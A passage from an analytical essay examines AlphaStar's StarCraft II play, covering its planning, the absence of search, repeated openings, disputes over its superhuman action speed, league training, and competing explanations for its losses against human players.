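His own tables, which list the order of AlphaStar's main strategic choices in each game, also contain evidence of a plan B. The Terran agent usually began with a second base, but in five games (3, 5, 15, 17 and 29) it began with a bunker. In all five, the human attacked early, with cannons, hidden barracks or a rush of roaches, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. AlphaStar won three of the five. It clearly had more than one plan, although it didn't always adapt. In games 1 and 8 it faced hidden barracks but didn't begin with a bunker.

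The distant bases are also weak evidence of a lack of planning, because Liu credits the same choice with giving AlphaStar an economic lead in Terran games 11 and 14.

His claim that AlphaStar rarely exploited information is better supported. He recalls MaNa's undisturbed observer and says he found no sign that AlphaStar tried to hide its plans or deceive an opponent. However, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion reports that Vinyals and TLO showed a game in which AlphaStar tried and failed to conceal a dark shrine, the building that gives access to dark templar.

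### Would search have helped?

Liu blames AlphaStar's lack of planning partly on the absence of Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs used. This search simulates many possible continuations from the current position and favours moves that lead to good results. AlphaStar's network instead turns what it has observed directly into an action.

Search is much harder in StarCraft II than in Go. A Go program can see the whole board and simulate any move exactly, while a StarCraft player can't see what is in the fog. AlphaStar makes between two and three decisions a second, so looking two minutes ahead would mean simulating more than 300 decisions, each with an enormous number of options, along with the opponent's possible moves. Vinyals and colleagues say that learning without a model of the game avoids the problems that imperfect models cause for search.

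Even a short search might have prevented some mistakes. With an accurate simulator, AlphaStar could have discovered that a building placed on creep would never appear. The decoy raids are a harder case because the harm came minutes later and depended on what MaNa or the ladder player did in the meantime. People handle this by thinking in larger steps, such as "leave six units at home and attack with the rest", rather than imagining every click. A search over individual actions would not automatically plan this way.

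A network can also play well without searching during a game. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that the network inside DeepMind's later Go programs plays at a professional level with search switched off, including in positions that were not in its training data. Other commenters replied that search had produced the network's training examples, so it had learned from many lines of play that never appeared on the board. Christiano thought this made training perhaps ten times faster but did not produce a different kind of ability.

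If he was right, the lack of search made AlphaStar's mistakes more likely but not inevitable. The ladder games fit that view, since the same networks sometimes changed plans successfully without search.

### A fixed opening against strangers

Liu calls AlphaStar's strategies dull. He compares them with those of Classic, a Korean professional who used six different tactics in six games against Maru in a 2019 final of the GSL, South Korea's leading StarCraft II competition. But Classic faced the same prepared opponent in every game, while AlphaStar played strangers who didn't know they were facing it.

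Variety has no value in itself against such opponents. Suppose three openings win 70%, 62% and 54% of games against the players on a ladder. An agent that picks one at random wins 62%, eight points less than if it always chose the best. No mixture can beat the best opening, because a mixture's win rate is a weighted average of the three. Liu himself says that league training teaches an agent the best response to a mixture of opponents, which can be a single opening.

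Surprise becomes valuable once opponents can prepare. If they learn to expect the best opening and cut its win rate to 45%, the agent needs its other two openings. AlphaStar's repetition in the ladder trial counts against its robustness in rematches but not against its understanding, because it had no reason to vary its openings there.

If AlphaStar has a fixed response later in the game, opponents can exploit it even when AlphaStar plays anonymously. An opponent who sees its whole army turn back for a transport can take advantage of that within the same game.

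### When "did not do" means "did not know"

When AlphaStar misses an action, Liu often infers that it had not learned the relevant rule, but three faults could explain why it never replaced its observer in the lurker game. The network might not have linked its losses to hidden units, it might have done so but estimated little benefit from a detector, or it might have ranked other actions higher every time.

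The network went three minutes without building a new detector, so it must have given that action a very low probability throughout, though the replay cannot show why. It chooses among actions by probability, and at its average pace it made at least 120 decisions a minute. If each decision had carried even a 1% chance of building a detector, the probability of three minutes passing without one would have been 0.99³⁶⁰, or about 3%. This treats the decisions as independent, which is only roughly true.

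Someone with access to the network could give it the same position twice, once with hidden attackers and once with visible ones, and compare how likely it was to build a detector. If the two probabilities were equal, it would be fair to say the network "did not know". If hidden attackers raised the probability from 0.01% to 0.5%, the network would have learned the connection but too weakly to use it. Commenters on LessWrong similarly concluded that arguments about how AlphaStar chose its strategies needed tools for examining networks.

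Korzekwa writes that either AI can make long-term plans, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or some tasks that seem to need these abilities can be done largely without them. Winning at StarCraft II doesn't show which is true, but the losses favour the second possibility for some parts of the game, such as responding to a raid.

### The dispute over speed

People also disagreed about how much strategy AlphaStar needed to win. If its unit control was beyond human ability, its wins are weak evidence that it made good decisions.

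In January 2019, DeepMind defended the December agents by pointing to their low average speed. In the second game against MaNa, Korzekwa measured about 180 actions per minute for AlphaStar and 270 for MaNa, but averages are a poor guide to speed in combat.

Aleksi Pietikäinen wrote the best-known criticism. According to Boing Boing, he argued that AlphaStar played with superhuman speed and precision, and that DeepMind had failed to limit it to what people can physically do and was probably aware of this. He blamed "spam clicking", the pointless repeat commands that he said AlphaStar had copied from human replays. He suspected that DeepMind wanted a stricter limit but couldn't impose one because the agent had not unlearned the habit.

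*Did AlphaStar just click faster?*, a LessWrong post about his article, gives his figures for AlphaStar as more than 1,000 APM over five seconds and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. He thought the fastest human could not sustain 500 for longer than a second or two. The first figure is probably too high because the on-screen counter double-counted actions, since the agents' real cap was 600. He also underestimated how long people can exceed 500. Korzekwa found professionals often reaching 550 to 600 over five seconds outside combat, and Serral once kept up 600 for ten seconds, though Serral was mostly managing his base and about a third of those actions came from holding down a key.

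Pietikäinen was essentially right about combat. Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals and could not confidently say that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM while fighting. One winner's highest combat reading was only 215. In the five December games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, and more than 500 six times, without misclicks or wasted commands. Korzekwa warns that he judged by eye which actions belonged to combat and that his software could be off by a few seconds, but those errors are too small to explain the gap.

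The spam-clicking explanation is much less convincing. A commenter on the same LessWrong post noted that pointless clicks and fast, useful ones are separate problems, and only the useful ones can turn the game into a contest of unit control. The two could be connected if DeepMind had raised the limit to make room for spam and the agent had later learned to use the whole allowance for fighting. But then the agent would have unlearned spam clicking, at least in battle, and Pietikäinen claims the opposite. DeepMind also trained AlphaStar Final under a much stricter limit.

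The strongest reply to the critics is that speed had never been enough before. According to the post, earlier StarCraft programs with no limit on their actions were not close to professional level.

### Control in the ladder games

AlphaStar Final's advantage was smaller. In the Protoss games, Liu gives it an average of 182 EPM, against 154 for its opponents, though its raw APM was lower, at 200 against 247. At one moment in Protoss game 30, the human had 461 APM to AlphaStar's 221, but only 48 of his actions were effective, while all of AlphaStar's were.

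Liu then adjusts for camera movement. Non-camera actions made up 68% of AlphaStar's operations and 51% of its opponents'. He multiplies these shares by the EPM figures and gets 124 useful non-camera actions a minute for AlphaStar and 78 for the humans, a lead of 58%. The same calculation gives leads of about 18% for the Terran agent and 42% for the Zerg agent.

These leads are probably too large, because the game's counter already seems to leave out camera movements. Both players play for the same length of time, so dividing each side's operations by its APM should give the same number of minutes. The Protoss averages give 4.8 minutes for AlphaStar and 7.1 for its opponents with camera movements included, but a much closer 3.2 and 3.6 without them. If EPM leaves out camera movements too, Liu has subtracted them twice, and the Protoss agent's real lead was 18%. The Terran agent would then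 have been slightly slower than its opponents, at 176 EPM against 179.

AlphaStar's peak rates of effective actions per minute (EPM) were lower than people's. Vinyals and colleagues report that 99.9% of the Protoss agent's EPM readings were below 503, compared with 739 for its opponents. This comparison overstates the difference, because a Zerg player who holds down a key to produce a dozen units gets credit for a dozen effective actions. That also helps to explain how a human reached 4,166 EPM in one of the Zerg games.

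None of these figures measures accuracy, which may be AlphaStar's biggest remaining advantage. Liu describes a fight in which zerglings attacked AlphaStar's workers. A sensible human would have fled, because the units overlapped and were hard to select. AlphaStar fought back with the workers, moved the injured ones to safety one at a time and lost none. TLO, who was helping DeepMind by then, found its control "excellent and precise" but not beyond what a human could theoretically do. But according to Scientific American, players who watched replays of AlphaStar Mid noticed actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a person.

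### How control can replace strategy

Good control makes bad decisions less harmful. Suppose the right army wins 70% of battles between equally skilled players and the wrong one wins 30%. A player with much better control might win 95% with the right army and 85% with the wrong one, so choosing the wrong army lowers the chance of winning by ten percentage points instead of 40. This is how AlphaStar's stalkers beat MaNa's immortals in his fourth December game.

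Liu argues that this also removes the pressure to learn strategy, since an agent that wins through control does not need to scout or deceive. The argument is incomplete because AlphaStar trained against other agents with the same speed and accuracy, so it could not count on beating them through control as it could a person.

AlphaStar's unit control could still have weakened its strategic training indirectly. A commenter on Korzekwa's analysis points out that good enough control changes which armies beat which. If an agent learns to rely on stalkers against immortals, that lesson holds in its league but is misleading about human play. New exploiters also began from the supervised policy, with much weaker control than the main agents. A main agent could probably beat many of their surprise attacks by fighting better, without learning to anticipate them.

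In DeepMind's test of action limits, agents with no limit did worse, which supports the idea that unit control competes with strategy for training time. Vinyals and colleagues found that doubling the limit lowered the rating by 129 points, almost as much as removing it did. By the paper's formulas, the agent with the normal limit would beat the one with the doubled limit in roughly 58% to 63% of games. A higher limit should not hurt a player who knows how to use it, so the result fits the paper's suggestion that faster agents neglect strategy to refine their tactics.

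Nobody measured the agents' strategies directly, so this remains a guess. A larger choice of actions could also have made learning slower in general. The experiment doesn't support a very tight limit either, because an agent with a tenth of the normal allowance scored only 1,145. Liu wants agents to be mechanically weaker than people, with deliberate errors in their control, so that they have to win by being clever. That would make wins easier to interpret, but it might not produce better strategy.

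### DeepMind's evidence and Churchill's doubt

DeepMind had good reason to think AlphaStar was becoming more robust. The main agents beat a growing share of held-out strategies, and their exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues also computed the mixture of league players that was hardest to exploit at each stage of training, and it consistently gave more weight to recent players. A copy of one main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later because newer players had completely overtaken it. If the agents had been cycling through the same strategies, older players would have returned to the mixture.

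All of this evidence concerns change over time and opponents that DeepMind had trained. An agent can become much more robust and still have large weaknesses. Dave Churchill, a StarCraft AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland and one of the paper's reviewers, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest system yet for any StarCraft game but remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen. He thought the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'".

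DeepMind nevertheless said that it had completed the StarCraft II challenge, and it had met its goal of reaching the top league under roughly human limits. Churchill was asking whether AlphaStar could play like a world champion, and the ladder games support his answer. But his remark about unseen strategies can't fully explain the losses, because several of the tactics that beat AlphaStar, such as lurkers and hidden barracks, were standard among human players.

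### What AlphaStar showed about general intelligence

The LessWrong essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* argued from these weaknesses that AlphaStar was not impressive as progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a person can. Its author was impressed that reinforcement learning worked at all in such a complicated game, and thought AlphaStar must have learned concepts such as "stay out of the range of that unit". But he saw no causal thinking such as "if I do this, they could do that, so I should do something else".

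In his view, league training only imitates such reasoning. If some agents learn to punish a plan, the agents that use it lose and change. The league can end up playing like someone who thought ahead, but only after an enormous number of games, and it has to repeat the process for every move and countermove.

The essay describes a Terran agent that trapped its own troops behind its factories. Terran factories can fly, so the agent only had to lift one. Instead it destroyed a factory and began rebuilding it before the troops could get out. A commenter traced the game to AlphaStar Mid, not AlphaStar Final. Another commenter described a Terran agent that raised its supply depots, which people do to shut out attackers, after the attackers had already run inside. In both cases the agent had learned a useful action without reliably connecting it to its purpose.

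The ladder results do not support one of the essay's predictions. The author thought the league's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks, so the Protoss and Terran agents had never practised against a strong late-game Zerg and were therefore weaker against human Zerg players than against other races. Those two agents won 20 of 27 games against Zerg (74%) and 23 of 33 against the other races (70%).

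In reply to the main argument, Christiano said that causal reasoning is "just another type of computation", which training could eventually find. He thought the open questions were how large a network it would take and whether people could train it by imitation. He guessed that it would need between a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. AlphaStar used 55 million when playing. The essay's author accepted that reinforcement learning could produce such reasoning in principle, but expected it to take too many resources without a new kind of design.

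AlphaStar's losses can't settle the disagreement about what would happen with more training or larger networks. Both sides expected a network of this size, trained this way, to make such mistakes, and a single system's failures reveal little about how others would perform. Another commenter objected to the essay's title, arguing that a general intelligence would also have to cope with a vast number of possible situations, so AlphaStar's success was relevant progress.

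### Three explanations and what they predict

AlphaStar could have lost because its opponents were equally strong, because its training experience had gaps, or because its learning method has a limit. Playing each opponent once isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, but playing them repeatedly could be.

| Explanation | Many games against the same agent | After retraining on the tactics that beat it |
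|---|---|---|
| Ordinary losses between equals | The human's win rate stays about the same | Little change |
| Gaps in experience | The human wins more after finding a gap | The tactic and its close variants stop working |
| Limit of the method | The human wins more after finding a weakness | The exact tactic stops working, but variants still succeed |

The view that these were ordinary losses best explains how many games AlphaStar lost, since it lost about as often as a human with its ratings would have. That view is worse at explaining which games it lost, because AlphaStar won only four of the 17 games with a clear early building attack. It also doesn't explain why AlphaStar repeated the same mistake for minutes.

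Inexperience could explain AlphaStar's trouble with the decoy raids and the shielded cannons, which other agents may rarely have tried in training. It can't explain the Terran agent's attempts to build on creep, because that agent trained against Zerg for 44 days and must have met creep constantly. The agent may have lacked a reason to learn that it couldn't build there, since training mainly rewarded the result of each game and a few failed attempts to build would seldom have changed that result.

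That points to a limit of the method, though a narrower one than Liu or the LessWrong essay proposed. League training corrects mistakes that regularly lose agents games, but a rare mistake can survive a great deal of experience. Training more agents to exploit that mistake would help, as ROA-Star's results with more varied exploiters suggest. The agent might still be able to learn to reason about new situations, but its training rewarded that ability only when it led to wins.

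The limited evidence from repeated play suggests that ordinary losses are not the whole explanation. According to a commenter on the LessWrong essay, a streamer beat AlphaStar 7–3 at the event where Serral lost to it, and had largely figured it out by the end. The commenter expected him to win more than 90% of another hundred games. The score alone doesn't prove this, because a player with an even chance in every game would win at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time. But ROA-Star's win rates also fell as three professionals became more familiar with it.

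Both of the other explanations predict such a decline, since the agents' weights stayed fixed. Distinguishing them would require adding the winning tactics to the league, retraining the agent and having the same people try small variations on those tactics. Nobody appears to have published that test for AlphaStar.
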